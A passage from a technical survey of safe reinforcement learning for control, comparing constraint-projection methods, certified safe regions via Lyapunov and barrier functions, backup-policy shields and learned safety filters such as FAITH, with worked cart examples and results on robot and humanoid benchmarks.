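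As the gradients approach opposite directions, both adjusted directions shrink to zero. Beyond a chosen angle between the gradients, the algorithm ignores the reward and follows g₂ alone, so safety takes priority when no step can improve both. But once the risk gradient is negligible, the algorithm follows the reward, even if some risk remains. This should help when the starting policy is infeasible, because the algorithm aims for the lowest achievable risk and doesn't have to reach a limit that no policy can meet.

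Hao and colleagues prove that, when the gradients of the return and the risk conflict, every update with a small enough step size raises the return and lowers the risk, unless the two gradients are exactly opposed. They also prove that the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of its minimum after a finite number of updates and stays there. Both proofs require exact gradients. The second also assumes that the risk gradient is small only when the risk is near its minimum, which rules out poor local optima.

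The finite number of updates can be enormous. With all the problem's constants set to 1, a risk tolerance of 0.01 and a return tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 2.6 trillion updates to reach the low-risk region, while the braking experiment used 1,600. The theorem shows that the method doesn't cycle forever, but not how fast the method works. It also concerns the average risk over the starting states, so an update can lower the average while making some starts less safe.

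In that experiment, a car had to stop before an obstacle. The cone-constrained policy was safe for all 15 test starting states, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe for all 15, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and P3O each failed for at least one starting state.

Hao and colleagues then ran four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which different robots drive or walk to goals. The table gives the violation rate, then the return, over the last 10% of training. PCRPO is an earlier method that also projects conflicting gradients.

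| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| P3O | 17.4%, 6.8 | 12.6%, 7.8 | 1.8%, 18.2 | 7.3%, 0.6 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| Cone-constrained | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |

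The cone-constrained method has the lowest violation rate in every column. Its return is the highest or close to it for the first three robots, but CPO and PCRPO have higher returns on the racecar. Part of its advantage may come from reducing risk for as long as it can, whereas CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O stop reducing cost once it is within their limit. PCRPO's much higher violation rates on three of the four tasks also suggest that projection alone isn't enough. The graded risk measure may matter as much, but the experiments don't test the two separately. The cone-constrained method still has a violation rate of nearly 5% on two tasks.

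## Staying inside a region proved safe, and what a small region costs

The methods covered so far train a policy and then test whether it obeys the constraint. The alternative is to choose a region of states first and prove that every state in it satisfies h(x) ≤ 0 and has some action, within the actuators' limits, that keeps the system inside the region. A policy that can only take such actions is safe however badly its training went, but it has to stay out of every uncertified state, including many from which it could have stayed safe.

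### How to certify a region

One classical tool is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases over time under a given controller. If W is such a function, a system that starts where W(x) ≤ ρ can never leave that set, because W would have to increase. The set is called a level set of W. Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, work this out for the double integrator, which is the cart. Under the controller u = −2p − 1.6v, the function

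W = 1.34p² + 0.5pv + 0.47v²

decreases at the rate p² + v², so each of its level sets is an ellipse that the cart can't leave. The proof holds only while the controller asks for no more than the available acceleration, |u| ≤ 1. They use ρ = 0.15, at which the controller already asks for up to 0.99.

Lyapunov functions have a different use in constrained Markov decision processes. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) look for a function L ≥ 0 with c(x) + γE[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) in every state and L(x₀) ≤ d. L(x) is an upper bound on the expected future cost, so the expected total stays within the limit d, but violations can still occur. The two uses coincide only when d = 0. If L(x) = 0, the inequality requires c(x) and L at the next state to be zero, so the states where L = 0 form a region that the policy never leaves.

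A *control barrier function* describes the region directly, without a fixed controller. Let B(x) ≤ 0 inside the region. The controller may take any action for which

dB/dt ≤ −α B(x),

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the region, B is well below zero and may rise quickly. As B approaches zero the permitted rate shrinks, and at the boundary B may not rise at all. For many mechanical systems dB/dt is linear in the action, so a safety filter can find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed by solving a small quadratic program at every step.

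For the cart moving right, B = p + v²/2 − 1 describes the whole feasible set, and dB/dt = v(1 + u). At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, B is −0.18. With α = 1, the inequality requires u ≤ −0.78, which is hard braking, although the cart could still stop 0.18 short of the limit. With α = 4 it requires only u ≤ −0.1, and with α = 10 it permits every action. Full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the region, so the filter can always find an allowed action.

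The constraint itself, h = p − 1, does not work as the barrier here because its rate of change is v, which the controller can't alter instantly. A common remedy, the high-order barrier function, applies the same idea twice. It first requires v ≤ α(1 − p), and the controller then chooses u to maintain that limit. With α = 1, this gives the region p + v ≤ 1. The cart has just enough braking power to stay in this region at speeds up to 1.

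The third approach is model-predictive control, in which the controller plans N steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. In Yang and colleagues' braking example, a planner with a short horizon detected the obstacle too late. To prevent this, the plan must satisfy the constraint at every step and end in a *safe terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system for ever. At the next step, the planner can drop the action it has just taken and add one that stays in the terminal set, so it always has at least one valid plan. A short horizon then causes excessive caution instead of a crash. For the cart, the terminal set could be all positions within the limits at rest. With steps of 0.1, full braking removes 0.1 of speed per step, so a five-step planner can never let the speed exceed 0.5, even in the middle of the track.

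### Why certified regions are small

The table compares five regions for the cart. The gentle ellipse uses the same Lyapunov construction with the controller u = −0.5p − v. The last column matters most when the reward rises towards the edge.

| Region | Share of the square of starts | Top speed at p = 0.5 | Furthest resting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible set, p + v²/2 ≤ 1 | 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
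| Half the braking power, p + v² ≤ 1 | 83% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Straight line, p + v ≤ 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gentle ellipse | 65% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Van Wijk and colleagues' ellipse | 16% | outside the region | 0.33 |

Part of the loss comes from the region's shape, because a parabola bounds the feasible set and neither a straight line nor an ellipse fits it well. Starting from rest at the centre, a cart following the best safe plan reaches the edge in 2 time units. A cart confined by the straight line has only reached 0.79 by then and needs about 5 time units to reach 0.99.

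The smallest ellipse is so small because of actuator limits. If the cart had unlimited acceleration, that ellipse could grow to eight times its area before touching p = 1. The gentle controller uses less acceleration, so its ellipse can extend to the position limit. Tuning the gains well can therefore avoid most of the loss in two dimensions, but finding good gains is much harder with ten state variables.

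A worst-case model can make the region proved safe smaller than necessary. Suppose the brakes deliver full power on a dry track but the designer can guarantee only half. The proof then has to assume half power. The half-power region excludes 1/6 of the square, although full power requires excluding only 1/12, and the trip to the edge takes 2.45 time units instead of 2. In general, if the designer can guarantee a fraction b of full power, the region excludes 1/(12b) of the square.

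Better shapes take more computation to verify. Grid methods can find the feasible set itself but become impractical beyond about five state variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation avoids the grid. It searches for a polynomial barrier and proves each required inequality by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares. For a polynomial of degree 8 in two variables, this means finding a symmetric matrix with 15 rows. In ten variables, the matrix has 1,001 rows and about half a million unknown entries. Yun and colleagues add that the resulting regions are often much smaller than those found with a grid, when a grid can be used.

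### Enlarging the region by learning the dynamics

If uncertainty about the dynamics makes the region small, the controller can gather data inside it, which can then be used to prove a larger region safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2017. Chow and colleagues describe it as using Lyapunov functions to guarantee that the learner can always return to a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which a controller brings the system back to rest.

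Suppose the cart's designer initially guarantees a braking power of 0.5 when the true value is 1. The cart can safely test its brakes anywhere in the region p + v² ≤ 1. If one test measures braking power with a standard error of 0.1, the average of 100 tests has a standard error of 0.01. Subtracting three standard errors from an average of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.97, which raises the permitted speed at p = 0.5 from 0.71 to 0.98. The permitted speed can rise this much because a single number describes the brakes. If braking power can vary with speed, tests at low speed provide little information about braking at high speed, and the region can grow only as fast as assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics allow.

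*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics, which gives every prediction an error bar. Before accepting the learner's action, the algorithm predicts what would happen if a simple linear controller took over on the next step. If the system would probably reach a known invariant set without violating the constraint, the algorithm takes the learner's action. Otherwise, it uses the linear controller.

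Let εₜ be the permitted probability of failure at step t. The theorem bounds the probability of any violation during the run by the sum of these probabilities. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.00001. For a Gaussian prediction, this only widens the required margin to 4.4 standard deviations, from the 2.6 that would be enough for 1% at a single step. Goodall and Belardinelli's more demanding assumptions are that the designer already has the linear controller and its invariant set, and that every run starts inside that set. Computing such a set normally requires a model of the dynamics, which the method is supposed to learn.

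In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the error bars with a finite number of sampled models and require each new policy to meet the constraint under all of them. As data accumulate, the models' predictions become more similar and the constraint becomes less restrictive. Each policy must also visit enough uncertain states, so the algorithm explores only when the policy with the best predicted return would provide too little information. They argue that earlier methods, including the one by Wendl and colleagues, tighten the constraint too much.

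Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers expected cost per episode, so it doesn't enforce a rule for every state. It also requires an initial policy that stays below the limit by some margin under every dynamics model the designer considers possible. The number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each component of the dynamics may differ from the prior model by up to 2, in the norm the proof uses, 99% confidence takes at least 250 samples with two variables and about 2.2 billion with ten. They acknowledge that the bound can be large and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but a run with fewer samples loses the guarantee.

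*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) assumes even less. The agent knows neither the dynamics nor the safe set. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the agent learns a barrier function from the labels. After each planned step, the barrier's safety margin must on average be at least a fixed fraction of its value before the step. The planner uses this condition in place of a safe terminal set.

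They also prove a bound on the probability that random disturbances push the system out of the region. An earlier theorem allowed for the largest possible drop in the margin at every step, however unlikely. Suppose the margin starts at 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, doesn't fall on average, and varies by about 0.01 per step. Over 100 steps, the earlier theorem bounds the probability of leaving at 15%. If the disturbances are Gaussian, the new theorem lowers that bound to less than one in a million. But both theorems assume that the barrier inequality holds for the real system, and a barrier learned from a limited number of labels may not satisfy it.

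### Enlarging the region with a backup policy

The other way to enlarge a region needs no new data. The designer certifies a small *base set* and chooses a backup policy that steers towards it. A state counts as safe if the backup policy, starting there, reaches the base set within time T without violating the constraint. These states form an invariant region, because the backup policy keeps the system inside it. Nobody has to write down the region's shape, because the controller can check whether a state belongs to it by simulating the backup policy from that state.

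For the cart, the base set can be all resting positions and the backup can be full braking. If the policy proposes full acceleration for 0.1 time units at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the cart would reach 0.595 at a speed of 1. Full braking would then stop it at 1.095, so the controller rejects the action. Coasting for the same time is safe because it brings the cart to 0.59 at a speed of 0.9, from which it can stop at 0.995. With T = 1, which is enough time to stop from a speed of 1, this test accepts exactly the feasible states in the square. With half-strength braking as the backup and T = 2, it accepts only the half-power region.

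Performance also depends on what happens after an action is rejected. *Model predictive shielding* switches to the backup policy, which would brake at full strength. A *backup control barrier function* finds the nearest safe action, which here is an acceleration of about 0.05. It calculates how a small change in the current action would alter each point of the simulated recovery, which gives one linear inequality per point. The inequalities always have at least one solution because the backup policy's own action leaves the simulated path unchanged.

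The controller has to be gentle enough for a proof inside the base set, but as a backup policy outside it, it should recover as fast as possible. Van Wijk and colleagues therefore use two controllers with a smooth transition between them. On the double integrator, they expand their ellipse with either a controller whose gains are 30 times larger or an approximation of the fastest possible return to the origin. Both give much larger regions than the original controller.

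The horizon T still limits which states the test accepts. They use T = 2 with an ellipse that reaches only to p = 0.35. A cart that starts at p = 0.5 with v = 1 and accelerates fully leftward is back at p = 0.5 after two time units. It is still outside the ellipse, so the test rejects the starting state, although the cart could have stopped at the edge after one time unit. A longer horizon would include this state but add more inequalities to check at every step.

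In a second simulation, a drone had to land in a narrow space between walls. The standard method, with one controller for both jobs, stayed far from the landing point. Separate controllers brought the drone much closer, but it landed only when the second controller's gains also changed during flight. All three versions were safe, so the size of the region alone determined whether the drone could land.

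### Learning the backup policy

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy with reinforcement learning in the first phase of their two-phase method, PS2-RL. The policy receives a reward of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it fails. It therefore learns to recover quickly and from as many states as possible. In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed while a task policy trains with SAC. The final layer of the task policy's network moves each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies the backup inequalities. Gradients pass through this layer, so the task policy learns which actions the layer allows.

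The learned backup policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation detects any state from which it can't recover, and that state is left out of the region. A poor backup policy therefore makes the region smaller but not less safe. According to the theory, the restriction can also reduce performance, because the best policy under the inequalities is the best safe policy overall only if some optimal safe policy satisfies them.

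They tested the method on two tasks whose reference paths were designed to leave the safe set. In lane-keeping, a vehicle with three state variables follows a sine wave that swings 2.5 m to each side, while the lane ends 1.8 m from its centre. Any policy that stays in the lane has a root-mean-square lateral error of at least 0.35 m, and driving straight down the middle gives an error of 1.77 m. In the second task, a quadrotor with ten state variables flies a vertical loop of radius 1.5 m in about two seconds, flipping over on the way, under a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. The ceiling alone forces an error of at least about 0.19 m, and hovering at the centre of the loop would give an error of 1.5 m.

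Each method was trained with ten seeds and tested on 1,000 episodes per seed. Every episode started in a state from which the backup policy could recover, so every violation was avoidable. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the tracking error, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Lane: safe | Lane: error | Quadrotor: safe | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
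| SAC, penalty of 1 per unsafe step | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
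| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

A small region can make tracking much worse, as the control barrier function shows. In lane-keeping, its error was 1.75 m, about the same as if the vehicle had ignored the sine wave. The lane-keeping barrier came from sum-of-squares optimisation, which was impractical for the quadrotor, so Yun and colleagues used a high-order barrier there. That barrier could restrict only the thrust and did not use the drone's ability to rotate, and the drone ended up further from the path than if it had hovered at the centre of the loop.

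The learned backup cut the error at full safety from 0.97 m to 0.53 m in lane-keeping and from 1.34 m to 0.59 m on the quadrotor. Both versions use the same base set and the same second phase, so the improvement must come from the backup policy. In lane-keeping, the hand-designed backup recovered within one second from 23% of a grid of states, and the learned one from 33%. For the quadrotor, recovery from states just below the ceiling rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The vehicle tracked its target speed less well with the learned backup (an error of 0.80 m/s, up from 0.43 m/s), but the reward gave far more weight to position.

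A longer horizon enlarges the region further. With a newly trained backup policy and three seconds to recover instead of one, the region covered 98.18% of the feasible set that a grid method found. That figure applies only to states at 5 m/s, and the tracking experiments used the shorter horizon.

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO were far less reliable. On each task, both had at least one seed whose policy violated the constraint in every test episode. CPO's policies also tracked worse than a vehicle that stayed in the middle of the lane, and the worst one ended up 77 m outside the lane. Both methods ran with a cost limit of zero. Under that limit, SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier can only rise, and CPO ignores the reward while it tries to recover. A looser limit might have improved their results, but it would also have permitted violations.

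The fixed-penalty results complicate the case against direct optimisation. A penalty of 1,000 gave no violations in 10,000 lane-keeping episodes. On the quadrotor it was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and its worst violation was 4 mm. This agrees with Massiani and colleagues' result that a large enough finite penalty can make the optimal policy safe. However, the tracking error was about twice that of PS2-RL with a learned backup. Yun and colleagues tried only one other penalty, 1, which was too small for lane-keeping. At the crest of the wave, a vehicle waiting at the edge of the lane loses 7.6 units of reward per step compared with one on the reference path, so leaving the lane gave more reward even after the penalty. A penalty of 20 or 100 might have been safe with a smaller error than 1,000 gave. There would still be no proof of safety, and 1,000 safe episodes from one policy are consistent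 with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

Model predictive shielding also simulates a learned recovery policy and had more time to recover, but it still violated the constraint in 2.2% of lane-keeping episodes, apparently because it switched rapidly between its two policies near the edge. Its task policy had also been trained without the shield.

Yun and colleagues also used the quadrotor to separate the effect of the safety layer from the effect of training with it. When they removed the layer from a trained policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in every episode, because the network had learned to do well only with the layer in place. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the tracking was much worse. Training through the layer reduced the position, velocity and attitude errors by 41% to 45%. This comparison used only the best of the ten seeds.

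The method scales much better than a grid. The computation for the most demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from three variables to ten multiplies it by about 37. The same change would make a grid with 100 points per variable 100 trillion times larger. Choosing an action for the quadrotor took 0.62 ms, well within its 20 ms control step. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time to 0.82 ms. The quadrotor remained safe in every episode, with a position error of 0.74 m.

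The guarantee depends on strong conditions. The designer needs an exact, deterministic model of the dynamics. A differentiable simulator could replace it, but the inequalities would then be approximate and need extra margins. The designer also needs a certified base set around a resting or steady state, though this set can be small. In lane-keeping, it extended only 0.21 m from the lane centre. Every run must start in a state from which the backup policy recovers. The controller checks the simulated recovery only at discrete times, so these must be close enough together.

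An error in the model can undermine the guarantee. If the cart's brakes are weaker than in the simulation, the controller still treats p = 0.5 and v = 1 as recoverable, and the cart crosses the limit. Assuming a braking power of 0.8 would allow for brakes that weak, but it would lower the permitted speed at p = 0.5 to 0.89. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and tests on real hardware to future work. Without a reliable model, the remaining option is to learn the safety filter from experience, without a proof that it keeps the system safe.

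## Learning safety and the task with separate components

A safety filter learned from experience can cover more of the feasible set than a small certified region. Most methods that learn safety this way start by dividing the problem according to the starting state. Let R(x₀) be the policy's return from x₀, V(x₀) its safety value (the largest h on the run) and V*(x₀) the lowest achievable safety value. The *two-case objective* is

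if V*(x₀) ≤ 0: maximise R(x₀) subject to V(x₀) ≤ 0,

if V*(x₀) > 0: minimise V(x₀).

Under this objective, a cart at p = 0.8 with v = 0.5 should get as close to the edge as it can without crossing it. If v = 1 at the same position, the cart should brake fully and keep the overshoot to 0.3, regardless of the reward. Yu and colleagues used this objective in 2022 with one policy and a network of multipliers. Later methods change how the policy learns the objective.

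### Conflicting updates in one network

Near the boundary of the feasible set, the cart gets more reward by accelerating but is safer if it brakes. A policy trained on both signals moves in the direction of their weighted sum, so what it learns depends on the weight. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FAITH, argue that penalties, multipliers and CRPO's alternating steps all share this problem, because reward and safety both act on the task policy. The two-case objective removes the conflict in infeasible states, where the reward no longer counts, but not in feasible states, where the constraint still applies.

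The split also creates a conflict between neighbouring states. At p = 0.5, a cart with v = 0.9 should accelerate a little longer, while one with v = 1.1 should brake fully. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an update that raises u in the first state usually raises it in the second. If the two outputs move together, the larger gradient determines the direction in which both move.

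Keswani and colleagues, who train from stored data, use the reward critic for transitions they estimate to be feasible and the safety critic for infeasible ones. They say this removes the need for a trade-off weight. However, both kinds of transition update the same network, and two hand-chosen step sizes set how strongly each critic acts. The step sizes therefore still act as a trade-off weight, though a less visible one that may well be easier to choose.

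The safe actions in a state can form separate groups, such as steering left or right of an obstacle. A policy that draws its actions from one bell curve may put much of its probability on the unsafe actions in between. Li and colleagues therefore use a diffusion policy, which can represent several groups at once. It follows the reward gradient in feasible states and the safety gradient in infeasible ones.

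### Improving the policy region by region

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the cleanest theory for such a split. Each iteration computes the current policy's return from every state, finds the region of states from which that policy stays safe, and then improves the policy by a different rule inside and outside that region. Inside, the new policy maximises return using only actions that keep the system in the region. Outside, it takes the action that minimises the feasibility function at the next state.

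Suppose the cart starts with a policy that brakes at half strength, which is safe where p + v² ≤ 1. Outside this region, full braking delays a violation the longest, so the first improvement switches to full braking there. Full braking brings the cart into the old region from essentially every feasible state, so one iteration recovers the whole feasible set. The return improves more slowly, because the first improvement still keeps a cart that starts in the old region inside it.

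For finite, deterministic problems with exact tables, the paper proves that the safe region never shrinks and that the return inside it never falls. The error in the feasibility function shrinks by at least a factor of γ per iteration. For the constraint decay function, which equals γᴺ for a violation N steps ahead, this means that after k iterations the policy cannot violate the constraint in fewer than k steps from a feasible start.

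The version for continuous states, built on SAC, gives up some of this separation. It uses one policy network and counts a state–action pair as feasible if the predicted feasibility value G is below 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this accepts violations 230 or more steps ahead. Inside the estimated region, the policy maximises return plus (1/t)·log(0.1 − G), so the penalty weight on G is effectively

1/(t(0.1 − G)).

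The algorithm multiplies t by 1.1 every 10,000 updates. At t = 1, the weight is 10 where the predicted risk is zero. After a million updates, t is about 13,800, and the weight reaches 10 only when G is within 0.000007 of the threshold, which is far less than a network's typical error. The theorem's guarantee of steady improvement doesn't apply to this version.

It still did well on four control tasks, with no violations from feasible starts across three training seeds. SAC-Lagrangian had no violations on three tasks and a violation rate of 8.9% on a quadrotor, while PPO-Lagrangian had violations on all four. The reported percentages suggest that each test used only about 15 to 24 starts, so the tests are weak evidence about rare failures. On lane-keeping, the new method's return fell short of a long-horizon planner's by a quarter of the gap between the planner and a random policy. SAC-Lagrangian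 had about the same shortfall and was equally safe on that task.

### Estimating how likely a violation is

When the next state is random, a start may be neither surely safe nor surely unsafe. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no split with an estimate p(x) of the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint. Their method, RESPO, minimises

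(1 − p)(−R + λC) + pC,

where C is the expected discounted sum of violations and λ a multiplier. Dividing by 1 − p shows that this is a penalty with weight

λ + p/(1 − p).

At p = 0 the weight is λ, and at p = 0.99 it is λ + 99. States with p near 1 therefore get a heavy penalty without a large λ. RESPO also scales each state's contribution to the multiplier update by 1 − p, so infeasible starting states, where p is near 1, raise λ much less than under ordinary dual ascent.

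States where a violation is certain still raise λ, partly because RESPO discounts the estimate of p. At γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead gives p = 0.37, so that state contributes 63% of its full amount. Since the limit on C is zero, λ can again only rise. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the convergence result holds only as far as a finite multiplier allows.

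The proof requires the critics to learn fastest, then the policy, then the estimate of p, then the multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues sped up the estimate, it tracked the current policy's failures instead of the safest policy's. They suggest that slowing it down let the multiplier grow too large before the estimate had converged. Both changes reduced the reward.

RESPO minimises the discounted sum of violations instead of the largest one. Ganai and colleagues point out that minimising only the largest violation does not reward a policy for returning to safety afterwards. Once the cart has overshot to 1.3, staying there gives the same maximum as driving back. But the sum can favour a severe, brief violation over a mild, long one. Suppose one manoeuvre crosses the limit by 1 for a single step and another by 0.1 for 20 steps. At γ = 0.99 their discounted sums are 1 and 1.8, so RESPO selects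 the first, which is a poor choice if h measures how hard a car hits a wall.

In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, RESPO generally had the best balance of reward and cost. On a button-pressing task, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations as RESPO. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations in an ablation, but its reward was close to zero.

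### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

A safety filter can remove the constraint from the task policy's objective. The policy proposes an action, the filter replaces it if necessary, and the policy learns from the reward for the action the system actually takes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce the return.

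Their theorem requires a *perfect filter*. In every feasible state, this filter leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it keeps the system in the feasible set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that does. The theorem also requires that every episode start in the feasible set, that the rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter not change over time. Under these conditions, every training run is safe. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided the algorithm's other conditions still hold. A policy within ε of the best filtered return is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

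The earlier backup-policy example shows why. With the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the safe actions run from −1 to about 0.05. A filter that replaces every larger proposal with 0.05 lets the policy take any of these actions and no others, so choosing the best proposal is the same as choosing the best safe action. This holds in every feasible state, so the filtered and constrained problems have the same Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal.

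The theorem requires the policy to train with the filter in place, but the replacement need not be the action nearest to the proposal. Training with the filter matters because the nearest safe action may be a poor one in the long run. For example, if a robot drives straight at a pillar, its filter may stop it just in time, but a policy that has never trained with the filter may keep proposing to drive forward. By training with the filter, the policy can learn to go round the pillar.

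If the filter is safe but too strict, it gives only the best policy within a smaller region, with the losses described for certified regions, and if it is too permissive, it allows violations. A perfect filter amounts to knowing the feasible set, so the theorem shifts the main difficulty to building the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle. One used a learned safety value. The other simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy and accepted an action only if the car could come to a stop. The simulation-based filter had no violations during task training in five seeds. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filters matched or exceeded the baselines' final return.

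The count of zero covers only the task policy's training. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, 20 times the goal task's budget, and a policy normally has some collisions while it learns to avoid them by trial and error. The simulation-based filter also needs a simulator while the system is running.

### FAITH step by step

FAITH (October 2026) learns the filter without a model and also defines what it does when no safe action exists. It trains four networks.

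The *safety critic* Q(x, u) estimates the largest h that will follow if the system takes action u in state x and then behaves as safely as possible. Its training target is the discounted recursion from earlier,

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{ h(x), Q(x′, μ(x′)) }.

Here μ is the *backup actor*, which learns to choose the action with the lowest Q. The target uses μ's action for the "as safely as possible" part, because searching all actions at every update would be slow.

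The *filter network* takes a state and a proposed action, ũ, and adds a correction to get the action that the system takes, u. It minimises

|u − ũ|² + w·max{ Q(x, u) + δ, 0 },

where δ is a safety margin and w is a weight that rises to a fixed maximum during training. If the proposal is already safe by the margin, the ideal correction is zero.

The *task policy* trains with PPO on the reward that results from the filtered actions. Its objective has no safety term, and the filter stays fixed during each policy update. The other three networks learn from a large memory of past transitions, including unsafe ones. On some runs the backup actor takes over at random, which gives the critic examples of the actions it has to evaluate. PPO doesn't train on these runs. The deployed controller contains only the task policy and the filter.

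If no action is safe, the penalty is active for every u, and the filter balances a small correction against a low Q. Let u_w be the action that minimises this loss and u_Q the action with the lowest Q. The loss at u_w cannot exceed the loss at u_Q, which gives

Q(x, u_w) − Q(x, u_Q) ≤ D²/w,

where D is the largest distance between two actions. For the cart D² is 4, so a weight of 400 brings the predicted violation within 0.01 of the minimum. With 29 joints and actions scaled to between −1 and 1, D² is 116, and the same guarantee takes a weight of 11,600. The bound assumes exact minimisation for each state, which a network only approximates. FAITH also minimises the largest violation, so Ganai and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

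### The cart and Car-Circle tests

On the cart, FAITH came very close to solving the problem from both feasible and infeasible starts. It was safe from every feasible start in all three seeds. Its average return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the analytically optimal controller. From infeasible starts, its mean largest violation was 0.1499. The theoretical minimum is 0.15, which is the average unavoidable violation over all starts (1/80) divided by the fraction of starts that are infeasible (1/12).

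The results of Yu and colleagues' multiplier network varied widely between seeds. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the instability of training the policy and multipliers against each other, though three seeds are too few to measure the variation well. A version of CRPO adapted to use the safety value crossed the boundary from feasible starts. PPO with a fixed penalty of 100 matched FAITH's mean violation from infeasible starts, so a filter was not needed for those starts.

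On Car-Circle, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which every start was feasible, FAITH was safe in 100% of runs, with an average return of 19.2. All the baselines had violations. When the filter was added only after the task policy had been trained, the return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs to 98.4%. Most of the loss was in return, which is consistent with the theorem.

### A humanoid near people

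The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to avoid an area that represented a person, and h measured how far any part of its body entered that area. Falling over did not count as unsafe. In one task the robot walked at a commanded velocity, and in the other it was also pushed at the start of each run.

The baselines were a walking policy with no filter and the same policy with a barrier filter on its velocity command. The filter assumes the robot can change velocity instantly, and its gain α sets how fast the robot may approach the person. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

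| Method | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Pushed: safe | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

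With FAITH, the walking robot kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter and had about two unsafe runs. These were avoidable, since the robot could have stood still. With the barrier filter at α = 1, it earned almost the same return but had about 12 unsafe runs, so FAITH improved modestly on a much simpler filter.

The push results are less convincing because FAITH had the highest safety rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.8 between two equally safe controllers. Its return was 31% lower than that of the barrier filter with α = 0, because it gave up its balance to fall away from the person. In runs where every method failed, FAITH entered the protected area by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.165 for the best barrier filter and 0.253 with no filter.

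The humanoid test also provides little evidence about separation itself. Zhang and colleagues left out the multiplier method, the CRPO variant and the fixed penalties, citing poor performance on the humanoid without giving figures. The barrier filter was applied to a walking policy that had not been trained with it, which probably lowered the return. FAITH used its filter to protect the person, but its task reward also included penalties for contact forces to protect the robot when it fell, with hand-set weights that were larger for the head and hands.

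Zhang and colleagues then ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes standing in for the person. The robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. These demonstrations did not include safety statistics or measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. The laser scanner updates 10 times a second and the controller 50 times, so a scan can be several control steps old.

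### The penalty inside the filter

FAITH removes the safety penalty from the task policy but adds one to the filter, and the filter's weight w matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum value of w.

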